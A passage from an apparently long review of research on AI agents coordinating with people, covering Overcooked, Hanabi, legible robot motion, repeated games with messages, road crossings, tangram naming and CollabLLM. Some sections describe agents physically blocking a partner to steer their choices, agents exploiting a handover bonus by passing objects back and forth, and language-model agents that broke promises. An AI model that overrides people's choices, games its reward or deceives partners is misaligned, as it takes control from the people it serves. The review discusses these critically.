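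where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that the agent would take there and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The second recording gives "dish near the partner" a value of almost 40. The first shows that putting down a dish leads to that situation, so this action also gets a value of almost 40. An additional penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the recordings, because the algorithm has no data to check them against.

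In a version of Asymmetric Advantages where the person's deliveries earned double, the trained agent left a dish near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped an onion, picked up the dish and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this way of passing a dish did not appear in the recordings.

Other tasks required the agent to change a person's plan for longer. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double, so the agent tried to stop its partner from using onions. Its network summarised the partner's recent behaviour in a set of numbers, z, much like the summaries in GAMMA and CECP, which the agent used to choose its actions. In one recorded game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, and then the agent went back to its own work.

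Ten people tested the agents, with 30 games for each method and layout. The agents trained to influence people scored higher than the alternatives, which included fictitious co-play on the first set of tasks. In the tomato tasks, the researchers also paired each agent with a program that always chose onions and could not be influenced. With this partner, all the methods scored about the same, so the advantage with people probably came from how the agent and the person responded to each other, not from faster cooking.

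The paper also reports that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which the researchers take as evidence of influence. This evidence is weaker because any team earns little at the start, while the pots are empty. It is also hard to know how many other people would respond the same way, because only ten took part, the same ten in both sets of tests.

### Steering a team towards a better pattern

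Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, developed influence-based team steering, or IBTS, which needs no human recordings. It begins by training five simulated teams. Each player gets a bonus for making a teammate's useful next move more likely:

max( q(y | o, a) − w(y | o), 0 )

Here y is the event that the teammate makes such a move within four steps, o is what the players observe, and a is the player's own action. The networks q and w predict the chance of y with and without information about a, respectively. If putting an onion on the counter raises a teammate's chance of taking the right next step from 30 to 50 per cent, the bonus is 0.2 before scaling. Another bonus, like the one in MEP, keeps the five teams different from one another.

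Rewarding every successful handover would be simpler, but agents can exploit this by passing the same object back and forth. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, agents with a handover bonus averaged 48 points, compared with 105 without a bonus and 156 with the influence bonus.

Next, a transformer learns to recognise which of the five teams the last 20 steps resemble. If p(m) is the probability it gives to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current pattern is

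Q = Σₘ p(m) · S(m)

The final agent trains with frozen players from these teams and gets a bonus of half the increase in Q over ten steps. Q is the average of the teams' scores, weighted by the probability that the current play resembles each team's. For example, suppose one team scores 0.9 and another 0.3. If the probability that the current play resembles the better team's rises from 40 to 70 per cent, Q rises from 0.54 to 0.72 and the bonus is 0.09. PACE and CooT use their estimate of the partner to choose a suitable response, while IBTS uses a similar estimate to move the whole team towards a pattern that has scored well before.

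The bonus is never negative, so it doesn't penalize the agent when Q falls. In principle, an agent could let Q fall and earn the bonus again as Q recovers. Sheng and Paleja keep the bonus small so that the game's reward matters more.

### The study with 30 people

Sheng and Paleja had 10 people play alone with an agent and another 20 play in teams of two people and one agent. Everyone played in three kitchens with each of three agents: IBTS, MEP and GAMMA. Players could not talk. The game waited for every player to choose an action, so the agents had no advantage in speed.

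The table shows the two settings in which IBTS scored significantly higher.

| Setting | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = .039) | 173.7 (p = .0039) |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = .035) | 423.0 (p = .035) |

In Pipeline, players must move onions through several steps before the onions reach a pot, so early actions earn no points. Sheng and Paleja argue that steering helps most in tasks like this. The results partly support this, but two-person teams showed no significant gain in Pipeline, and single players showed none in Forced Coordination.

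These results come from ten single players and ten pairs. The researchers corrected the p-values for two comparisons within each setting, but they made 12 comparisons in all. If they had corrected for all 12, only the lead over GAMMA in Pipeline would have remained significant.

The kitchens always came in the order Forced Coordination, Pipeline, Asymmetric Advantages, so practice or tiredness could have affected each one differently. This makes it harder to say where steering helps most. The order of the agents was random, so the fixed kitchen order does not by itself favour IBTS.

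It is also unclear how much the steering itself contributed, because no one played with an agent that had trained with the same five teams but without the steering bonus. The study also left out TALENTS because that method uses ready-made high-level actions, although Sheng and Paleja say this newer method outperforms MEP and GAMMA.

### Who should lead?

An agent may have good reason to lead if it has information that the person lacks. In the tomato task, a partner who doesn't know about the bonus will keep choosing onions, and an agent that only adapts will help them make the less valuable soup. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents could act as coaches, and their results with people show that steering can raise the score.

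Leading can also prevent confusion. If two people in a corridor both try to adapt, they may keep stepping to the same side until one of them commits. An agent that was not designed to steer can still limit what the person does. The self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues made people step around them, which determined how the team worked but did not benefit it.

However, people may value having a say more than delivering a few extra soups. They rated CEC, which tended to get out of their way, above E3T, which scored higher. In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, people gradually took over more deliveries. If they simply liked delivering soup, an agent that steered them back to the onions would have taken away a choice that caused no visible loss in score.

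The score may also leave out something the person cares about. A cook might avoid tomatoes because a guest is allergic to them, and an agent that blocks the onions to steer the cook toward tomatoes would then cause harm if it succeeded. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Sheng and Paleja warn that steering could disrupt coordination between people or favour efficient patterns that some of them dislike. Their participants rated IBTS fairly well compared with the other agents, but still trusted their human teammates more.

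These studies cannot settle the dispute because none of them had people play with a leading and a following version of the same agent. The case for steering is strongest when the agent has relevant information and the score covers what the person wants. Even then, leaving a dish on the counter gives the person more choice than blocking the onions, because the person can ignore the dish. In the tomato task, a short message about the bonus might have worked as well as either method, but the agents had no way to send one.

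## Making intentions readable and following social norms

People also have to predict the agent. A cook who cannot tell whether the agent is about to fetch a dish or an onion has to wait, guess or get in the way, even if the agent has predicted the cook perfectly. If the agent cannot send messages, the cook can judge its intentions only from its movements.

Readable behaviour can partly replace a convention. When two people approach each other in a corridor and one moves to the left from several metres away, the other can see where to pass, whether or not they share a rule about sides. If the first person walks down the middle until the last step, the other can't tell which side they have chosen, even if they chose it long before.

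### Predictable and legible motion

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together, a straight path is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. A path that swings out to the right is more legible because it reveals the goal sooner, but someone who knew the goal wouldn't expect the detour.

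Both definitions assume that people expect others to move efficiently, an idea that Dragan and Srinivasa took from psychological research on how people interpret actions. A predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost, which for an arm reaching across a table is

C = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

To plan a legible path, the robot estimates what an observer would believe at each moment. Let D(G) be the detour for goal G: the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. The observer's belief in G is

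P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−D(G))

Suppose both cups are equally likely to be the goal at first. Early in a straight reach, the detour might be 0 for the right-hand cup and 0.2 for the left-hand one, so the right-hand cup has a probability of 55 per cent. If the arm swings out, the detours might be 0.1 and 1.1, and the probability rises to 73 per cent. The legible planner looks for the path that makes the true goal most probable on average, with more weight on the early part of the movement. The inference is the same kind an agent makes about its partner's type, but here the person makes it and the robot tries to make it easy.

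### Fetching cups for tea

Dragan and colleagues tested these ideas in a mock coffee shop. A robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and a person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was fetching. Eighteen people each completed four orders with three programs. One program moved the robot predictably, one moved it legibly, and the third used functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. Movements to a given cup took the same time in all three programs.

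The main measurement came from the third order, where the cups were far from the robot and close together. People identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01). In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, the type of motion made no difference because a straight reach was already clear enough.

The time needed to complete the third order did not differ significantly (p = .27). Some people worked out the right cup early but looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. The saving may still be real, because 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one study in 100. The published test seems to have treated the 54 trials as coming from different people, so it made little use of the fact that everyone had tried every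 program.

Functional motion did much worse than the other two, and one participant said the robot "tricked me". However, the researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible, so the result reflects a bad case of functional motion rather than a typical one.

Twelve people preferred the legible program. They also tended to rate its motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, which contradicts the definitions. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched videos of the two motions without having to guess a goal. They chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. People who work with a robot seem to decide afterwards that the motion they found easy was the one they had expected.

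Legible motion did not make people feel safer than predictable motion in this experiment, but later studies cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that it can improve perceived safety, comfort and trust. Taking a detour to make motion legible also requires free space, but *Through the Clutter* (2024) points out that tasks where a robot's help would be useful, such as cleaning and sorting, rarely take place on a clear table.

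### Messages between players with different interests

An agent's movements can show what it will do in the next few seconds, but they can't easily express a plan for the next 20 rounds of a game. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) developed a learning algorithm that also sends and responds to short messages. They tested it in games that two players repeat many times.

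In these games, players can receive different payoffs. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore has to guard against exploitation, a danger that doesn't arise in common-payoff games such as Overcooked and Hanabi.

The version without messages, S++, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies called experts. Some simply play their part in a compromise, such as always cooperating or taking turns. Others offer the same compromises but punish a partner who breaks the deal, until the partner is worse off than if they had kept to it. S++ also has an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff it considers achievable, and it picks from the experts that could reach this level. After following an expert for m rounds and earning an average of R per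 round, it updates the level:

new α = λᵐ · α + (1 − λᵐ) · R

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α starts at 4, λᵐ is 0.9, and the algorithm keeps earning only 1 point per round. The level falls to 3.7, then to 3.43, and after four updates to 2.97. Mutual cooperation pays 3, so a cooperative expert now qualifies.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms, and only S++ performed near the top on every measure when playing with other algorithms. When playing with people, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

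The researchers then added "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. The new version, S#, chooses messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. The list has 19 messages in the preprint by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017). Its choice depends on the expert it is following. When that expert punishes broken deals, S# first proposes a deal and threatens to punish a breach. It then praises a partner who complies, or announces the punishment and later forgives. The messages come from the strategy S# is about to follow, so they are usually true.

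S# also considers its partner's messages. If the partner proposes an acceptable plan, S# chooses among the experts that fit it. It gives less weight to messages from a partner who repeatedly fails to follow through, and stops making proposals to one who keeps ignoring them.

### Cooperation with and without messages

In the last of three studies, 66 people played with one another and with S#, without knowing which kind of partner they had. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. The paper shows the rates of mutual cooperation in charts, and they compare as follows:

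| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Low | About twice as high |
| A person and S# | Low | About twice as high |
| Two copies of S# | About as high as the other pairs with messages | Highest of all |

Without messages, S# cooperated much better with a copy of itself than with a person, a pattern that *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* also emphasises. But messages helped pairs of people as much as they helped people paired with S#, so the difficulty of cooperating without them did not come only from having a machine as a partner.

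Pairs of S# did best partly because they kept cooperating once they started and usually kept their promises. Many people cooperated for several rounds and then stopped, which nearly always reduced their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S#, assuming nothing else about their play changed. Friendliness seems to have mattered less, since S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise.

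S# both sent messages and responded to them, so the main study does not show which helped more. An earlier version that sent messages but ignored the ones it received earned much more than S++ did when playing a block-sharing game with people, so announcing a plan can help by itself.

Hiding the partner's identity may also have helped, because people tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. In an experiment with 1,152 participants, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compared selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents in games with communication. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people do with one another. These agents sometimes broke their promises, so strict honesty may not be necessary for getting people to cooperate.

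When both players receive the same reward, neither gains by deceiving the other. A message that tomato soup earns double the reward should therefore be easier to believe than an offer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and threats would serve little purpose.

### Who crosses first?

A pedestrian and a driver approaching the same crossing have no time to negotiate who goes first. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people settle this through speed alone. In their computer game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. Each player can speed up, slow down or keep the same speed.

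The vehicle and the pedestrian each start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend changing speed, until those 50 points run out. The first to cross gets another 50. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. Their combined score therefore cannot exceed 150. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have separate payoffs, but both lose heavily if they fail to coordinate.

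Ninety-six people played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played together while the third played with a program, and nobody knew which partner they had. The pairs of people played 3,456 games, each lasting about six seconds. The researchers sorted these games by total score, put collisions in a separate category, and compared successful crossings with failed ones, identifying three principles.

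Predictable outcomes were the first. A small neural network, trained on the human games, used the last second of movement to estimate the probability of each outcome: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely and about 0.54 when their probabilities are 90, 8 and 2 per cent. In the best games, entropy fell quickly. In games that ended in a collision, it stayed high until late. Yang and colleagues also added it up over the whole game and found that a total of 5.27 separated the best crossings from the rest. Low entropy is not a good sign in every case, because it is also low when a collision is almost certain.

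Successful players also had complementary priorities, with one claiming the crossing and the other giving way. The researchers gave each player an angle

θ = arctan( r_other / r_self )

r_self rises with the player's own average and current speed, and r_other rises with the other player's average speed. An angle near 0° means the player is pushing ahead, and one near 90° means they are giving way. If the ratio is 1/3 for one player and 3 for the other, their angles are about 18° and 72°, which add up to 90°. In the best games, the sum soon settled near 90°. Before collisions, it stayed below 90° because both players were pushing ahead.

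The sum of the two players' angles can be misleading, because two players at 45° each also total 90° without having settled who goes first. Psychologists use the same kind of angle to describe how much someone values another person's gains, but here it depends only on movement.

The third principle was recognising who had the advantage. A player who started closer or faster was more likely to cross first. When the starting conditions were balanced, the vehicle went first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller penalty for a collision.

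### From principles to a partner

Yang and colleagues wrote the three principles into a prompt for language models. The prompt listed the current entropy and angles, with instructions for responding to them. For example, the model should act decisively if total entropy passed 5.27, slow down if both players were pushing ahead late in the game, and speed up at the start if it had an advantage. The researchers compared this prompt with three others: a plain prompt that only described the game, a cautious prompt that prioritized avoiding a collision over crossing first, and a prediction prompt that required the model to predict the person's next movement before choosing a speed.

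Language models respond too slowly to play this game live, so the researchers had five models take over from a player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded games. The other player's movement was recorded and did not react to the model. For the live test, the researchers used distillation, training small neural networks to copy the decisions that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had made with each prompt. Only these networks played with people.

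Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games, 18 with each of the four networks. They thought that other participants were among their partners. The norms network and its partners achieved nearly four times the total score of the plain network and its partners, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people. The paper's percentages and its lists of individual scores imply roughly these averages per game:

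| Pair | Agent's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt and a person | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Prediction prompt and a person | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Cautious prompt and a person | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Norms prompt and a person | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Two people | – | 42 each | 83 |

The norms network's total was only 12 per cent higher than the cautious network's. A simple instruction to put safety first had already raised the total about 23 points above that of human pairs, and the norms added another 13. The principles look far more important in the comparison with the plain prompt.

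The prediction and cautious networks scored almost the same for themselves, but people scored nearly twice as much with the cautious one. People playing with the norms network scored more than it did, so it did not gain its points at their expense.

The 43 per cent lead is over the average for human pairs, whose scores varied widely. In one of the 32 groups, pairs averaged 128 points a game, more than the norms network and its partners did. The human pairs were different people from the 24 who played with the networks. To compare networks, the paper uses Welch's t-tests, which treat the samples as independent even though the same people played with all the networks.

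The norms prompt also contained more information than the others, including an entropy estimate based on thousands of human games, so the study cannot separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of the principles.

### Why copying the best games worked badly

Yang and colleagues also trained four networks by behaviour cloning. One learned only from decisions in the highest-scoring class of human games, and the others learned from progressively wider selections, up to all the games. They then paired these clones and the four distilled networks with one another in simulated games. The clone trained only on the highest-scoring games scored lower than the other three clones.

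In the best games, one player keeps a steady speed and lets the other accelerate through, so nothing goes wrong. An agent trained to imitate only these games never learns what to do when both players speed up and one has to brake. Lower-scoring games contain many such recoveries. Choosing only the best games also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of the result.

None of the clones matched the norms network. The researchers tested only one small network design, and no people played with the clones, so their conclusion that imitating movements cannot recover the logic of human coordination is too broad. The principles came from the same recordings, so the recordings contained the necessary information, and the clones may have been a poor way to extract it. In other simulations, agents trained by reinforcement learning with the three principles as reward terms did better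 than those rewarded only for the game's score.

### When it matters who has the advantage

The researchers also tested prompts with only some of the principles. With recorded people as partners, recognising the advantage reduced the risk of collision less than the other two principles did, and adding it to one of them sometimes made no further difference. It mattered much more in self-play, where networks without it consistently scored lower.

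A recorded person has already decided whether to go or wait, so the agent only has to detect that decision and respond. Two copies of the same network, by contrast, respond to each other in the same way, so both may speed up or both may wait, like two people who keep stepping to the same side of a corridor. A rule that the player with the better starting position goes first gives each copy a different role. Strangers can follow this rule without agreeing on it beforehand, much as they can both choose the only lever with a reward of 0.9.

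People react to the agent, which a recording can't do, but they don't follow the agent's own rule as a copy would. The live study did not include a network that lacked only the advantage principle, so it is unknown how much this principle helps with people. It would probably matter most when both players hesitate.

Designers also have to decide which norms an agent should follow. The prompt included instructions for the vehicle to be more assertive and the pedestrian to yield more, because the pedestrian would lose more in a collision. These instructions match how people behaved in a game played for points. On a real street, a driverless car that followed them would press ahead because the pedestrian is easier to hurt.

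## Language-model agents working with people

A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. It may therefore have already learned many human conventions that a Hanabi or Overcooked agent would have to learn from recorded games. But people working together also make up new conventions, such as a short name for something they mention often. The model can't learn these from its training text, so it has to establish them with its partner.

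### Naming shapes together

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* using tangrams, which are figures that look vaguely like people and are made of simple geometric pieces. Two partners see the same ten figures. One, the director, describes a marked figure in writing, and the other, the matcher, picks the figure that seems to fit. Both then find out whether the choice was right. They swap roles every round for 50 rounds, so each figure is described five times.

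Calling a figure "the ice skater" is no more correct than calling it "the dancer", so the name is a convention, like keeping left in a corridor.

The AI player was OpenAI's GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort. It received the same instructions as the human players, plus a required format for its answers. In the first experiment, 109 students completed the game with either another student or GPT-5, without being told which. GPT-5 also played with copies of itself.

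The researchers measured accuracy, the length of the descriptions and how much wording carried over from one description of a figure to the next. The last measure divides the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across the two. If "leaping dancer, diamond head" becomes "leaping dancer", the descriptions share two of four words, which gives 0.5. The table compares the start of the game with the end.

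| | Two people | A person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct choices** | 81% → 93% | 54% → about 70% | 56% → 99% |
| **Words per description** | 20 → 6 | Down to about 30 | 58 → 56 |
| **Shared wording** | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.30 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |

Pairs of people replaced long descriptions with short names, as people usually do in this game. The copies of GPT-5 also came to understand each other almost perfectly, but they kept writing nearly 60 words each time. Mixed pairs improved a little on all three measures but were still far behind pairs of people at the end.

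When people described figures to each other, 68 per cent of their descriptions were just a comparison, such as "the ice skater". Between copies of GPT-5, only 5 per cent were. The rest of GPT-5's descriptions listed triangles and angles, with or without a comparison. When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a name that it then failed to use.

GPT-5 also made poor use of feedback when it directed a person. In every other combination of director and matcher, the director kept more of its previous wording if that wording had worked. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference to how much wording it kept.

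The 99 per cent is a self-play score, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could agree on names with a different model. Both players had the same network and prompt, so they probably noticed the same features of each figure. Even the self-play result may depend on the task. Zeng and colleagues (2026), cited by Jones and colleagues, found that pairs of AI players became less accurate over time in a similar game with pictures of baskets, where the same partner was the director throughout.

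### Writing like a person was not enough

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They had adjusted this humanlike prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled human ones. The experiment had 32 pairs of people and 78 pairs of a person and GPT-5, 39 with the original prompt and 39 with the humanlike one.

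With the new prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were about as short as those between people. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = .04), but accuracy (p < .001) and shared wording (p = .004) both remained well below the levels in human pairs. GPT-5 also now kept more of a description after a success, so neither long descriptions nor ignored feedback can have been the whole problem.

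With the same prompt, copies of GPT-5 were accurate, brief and consistent with one another. A developer who tested the prompt only in those games would have concluded that it worked.

People also found it hard to tell whether GPT-5 was human when it had the humanlike prompt. With that prompt, 59 per cent thought it was, which is no different from guessing, compared with 12 per cent with the original prompt. A person who believes their partner is human may expect it to pick up a name after one use and not understand why it doesn't.

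Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a shared way of interpreting the world before they can build conventions. The experiments fit this conclusion, but they used only one model and one kind of picture. GPT-5 may simply see tangrams differently from people, in which case the mixed pairs might do better at a text-only task.

### Overcooked and Hanabi without practice

Earlier tests of language models in cooperative games had seemed more encouraging. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on two games they had not been trained to play. Each model read a description of the game and the current situation, then chose an action such as "pick up onion", which an ordinary program turned into steps across the game's kitchen.

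In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo played with the human proxies from Carroll and colleagues' project. In the Counter Circuit layout, it scored 140 points from one starting position and 100 from the other, compared with about 70 and 58 for an agent trained with a human clone. GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each position because it was slow and expensive to run.

In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points when playing with a copy of itself, while specially trained agents averaged about 24. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's actions before choosing a move, then check that the move was safe. Without these two steps, it averaged 4.3 points and lost all its lives in every game.

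But GPT-4-turbo played about as well with new partners as with itself. In a separate set of three games per pairing, it averaged 13.7 points with itself, 15.0 with a level 1 off-belief agent and 12.0 with a level 4 agent. SAD, which had learned by self-play, fell from 23.7 with itself to 11.3 and 8.0 with those partners. Agashe and colleagues call the language model robust to unseen partners. The results support that, as far as three games can, but a player who uses few conventions is also less affected when a partner doesn't share them.

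Newer models play Hanabi better. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models that reason at length before answering mostly scored above 13, and the others below 10. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what the latest models can do.

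When Ramesh and colleagues mixed two models in a Hanabi team, its score was between those of teams made up of copies of either model. Unlike self-play agents, the language models had not practised the game with their own copies, so they had no private codes for a different model to misread. The tangram game is harder for mixed pairs because partners have to create a code to do well.

For Overcooked, recent scores appear in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. It compares a new method, Co-π-tree, with two agents that consult a language model during play, ProAgent and CausalPlan, and with older trained agents. Averaged over the five standard kitchens and both starting positions, the scores with unfamiliar AI partners are:

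| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Co-π-tree | 154 |
| CausalPlan | 144 |
| ProAgent | 142 |
| COLE | 119 |
| MEP | 109 |
| Fictitious co-play | 109 |
| Self-play | 99 |

The paper reports a 35.4 per cent improvement over the average of all the other methods, including the weakest, but the improvement over CausalPlan is about 6 per cent. The language-model agents gain most in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. They have no consistent advantage over the trained agents in Forced Coordination.

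### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

A chat assistant usually learns from ratings of single replies. If a user asks for help with an article, a complete draft looks more helpful than a question about tone, so training favours the draft even if the user spends ten minutes correcting it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward for a reply depend on the rest of the conversation.

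Let h be the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, m the assistant's reply, and g the user's goal. The conversation could continue in many ways, and f is one of them. The reward for the reply is

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

where E is the average over the possible continuations. The reward for a whole conversation t adds up three things:

R(t | g) = task success − min(λ · number of tokens, 1) + engagement

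Task success compares the result with a reference answer, for example by running the finished code. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, so the second term penalises conversations that make the user read and type a lot. λ sets how large the penalty is, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

Real users can't continue every conversation several times, so a language model plays the user. It is given the goal, imitates the user's style, and typically simulates only the next turn or two. The assistant is then trained to prefer the replies with higher rewards. The method resembles training an Overcooked agent with a human proxy, except that the proxy is a general model instructed to act like a person rather than a model trained to imitate recorded human play.

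In one example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. The ordinary assistant immediately wrote a program that also deleted common words and changed everything to lower case, without asking whether the user wanted this. CollabLLM asked which options the user wanted. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the program higher. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When the reward took the next two turns into account, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to working code.

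Wu and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on document editing, coding and mathematics. They then tested the coding version on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions from another source. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. It also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to, answering 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

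### CollabLLM with real users

In the study with people, 201 Mechanical Turk workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the original Llama model, or that Llama model prompted to ask questions. They had at least eight exchanges with the assistant.

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent, compared with the original model. Sessions averaged 28 minutes, so this saved about three minutes. People who used the model with the prompt took longest, and some complained that it kept asking the same questions, so CollabLLM's benefit did not come simply from asking more questions.

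The 17.6 per cent seems to be a difference in percentage points. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9 per cent rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3 per cent for the original model. These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, and at those sizes the difference is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ .06). The difference in how many people found the assistant highly engaging, 63.8 against 42.6 per cent, is statistically significant (p ≈ .02).

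The writers judged their own documents, and people may like a text more after an assistant has asked for their opinions. Independent readers could have checked whether the texts were better. Still, this is one of the few methods for training language models with simulated users that was then tested with real users, and the results from both were in the same direction.

A related experiment suggests that such training could also help with naming. Jones and colleagues describe work by Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), in which models that can read images did not form conventions until the researchers trained them for both successful communication and short messages. After that training, the models formed conventions with human listeners. The model was always the speaker, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have adopted a name that a person proposed.

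### Playing in real time

Large language models are usually too slow to choose every move in a live game of Overcooked. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one.

The large model, GPT-4o, observes the partner and estimates what they know about the recipes and tools, then how they like to work, for instance whether they make whole orders alone or prefer to share the steps. It then predicts what they intend to do next. The small model uses the latest estimates to pick one of 21 actions, such as "Cook Alice Soup", and a simple program carries out the steps. The two models run at the same time, so the agent keeps moving while the large model updates its estimates. The small model may act on an estimate that is a few seconds old, which matters little for a partner's habits but more for their next move.

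Both experiments paired the agents with people. In the first, a human player followed a fixed strategy for five games with each agent on each of three maps. In the second, 30 people played with every agent in random order, using any strategy they liked, and rated each one from 1 to 5. Players and agents could not exchange messages. The table gives the scores from the first experiment and the ratings from the second.

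| Agent | Score: Ring | Bottleneck | Quick | Rating: Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| DPMT without reasoning about the partner | 44 | 23 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

HLAgent is an earlier design that also combines slow and fast models. DPMT's lead over it is clearest in Bottleneck, where the cooks have to share a narrow passage. The 30 participants also scored highest with DPMT on all three maps.

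The comparison with HLAgent is somewhat unfair, because HLAgent was designed to follow spoken or written commands and nobody could give it any. The drop without partner reasoning is also hard to interpret. Removing partner reasoning left the small model with no help from the large one, so the drop could reflect the loss of advice in general rather than the loss of understanding the partner. A better test would use an agent whose large model planned the cooking but ignored the partner.

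Co-π-tree also avoids the delay, by using the language model only before the game. The model writes if-then rules, some to predict the partner's next action and others to choose the agent's own. A program plays a game with these rules and records what went wrong. The language model then rewrites the faulty rules, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. This approach cut the delay during play by 97.1 per cent. The networks that learned the norms prompt for road crossings removed the delay in much the same way, but a person can read Co-π-tree's rules and see why the agent went for a dish. However, the finished rules can't change when a partner does something they don't cover.

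### Teams with simulated colleagues

Studies of long office tasks are expensive to run with people, so researchers often use language models to simulate the people. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions this way. An AI agent and up to two simulated colleagues, all played by DeepSeek V3.2, analysed archaeological data to answer questions such as when copper use first peaked. One colleague had instructions to think like a data analyst and the other like a researcher.

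The researchers compared ordinary teams with more structured ones. Before starting, the structured teams wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. They also decided which actions required a particular colleague's approval. The table gives average performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Team | Ordinary | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
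| With a data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| With a researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Ordinary teams did worse with more colleagues. In one session, the colleagues' comments never led to a check on the agent's method, and the team submitted an answer based on the wrong criterion. With more structure, the largest team did best, although it beat the agent working alone by only about one standard error.

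Whether this would help real people is an open question. The largest structured teams sent 18 messages per session, three times as many as the ordinary ones, and a simulated colleague doesn't get bored or approve something unread to save time. More fundamentally, a team in which one model plays every part resembles the pairs of GPT-5 copies in the tangram game, which understood each other far better than they understood people, so misunderstandings between a person and a model may be rarer in these sessions than in a real office. Kotalwar and colleagues present the simulations as a way to find ideas worth testing with people, and say the simulated colleagues should be checked against records of real teams.

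### Comparing models with people without pairing them

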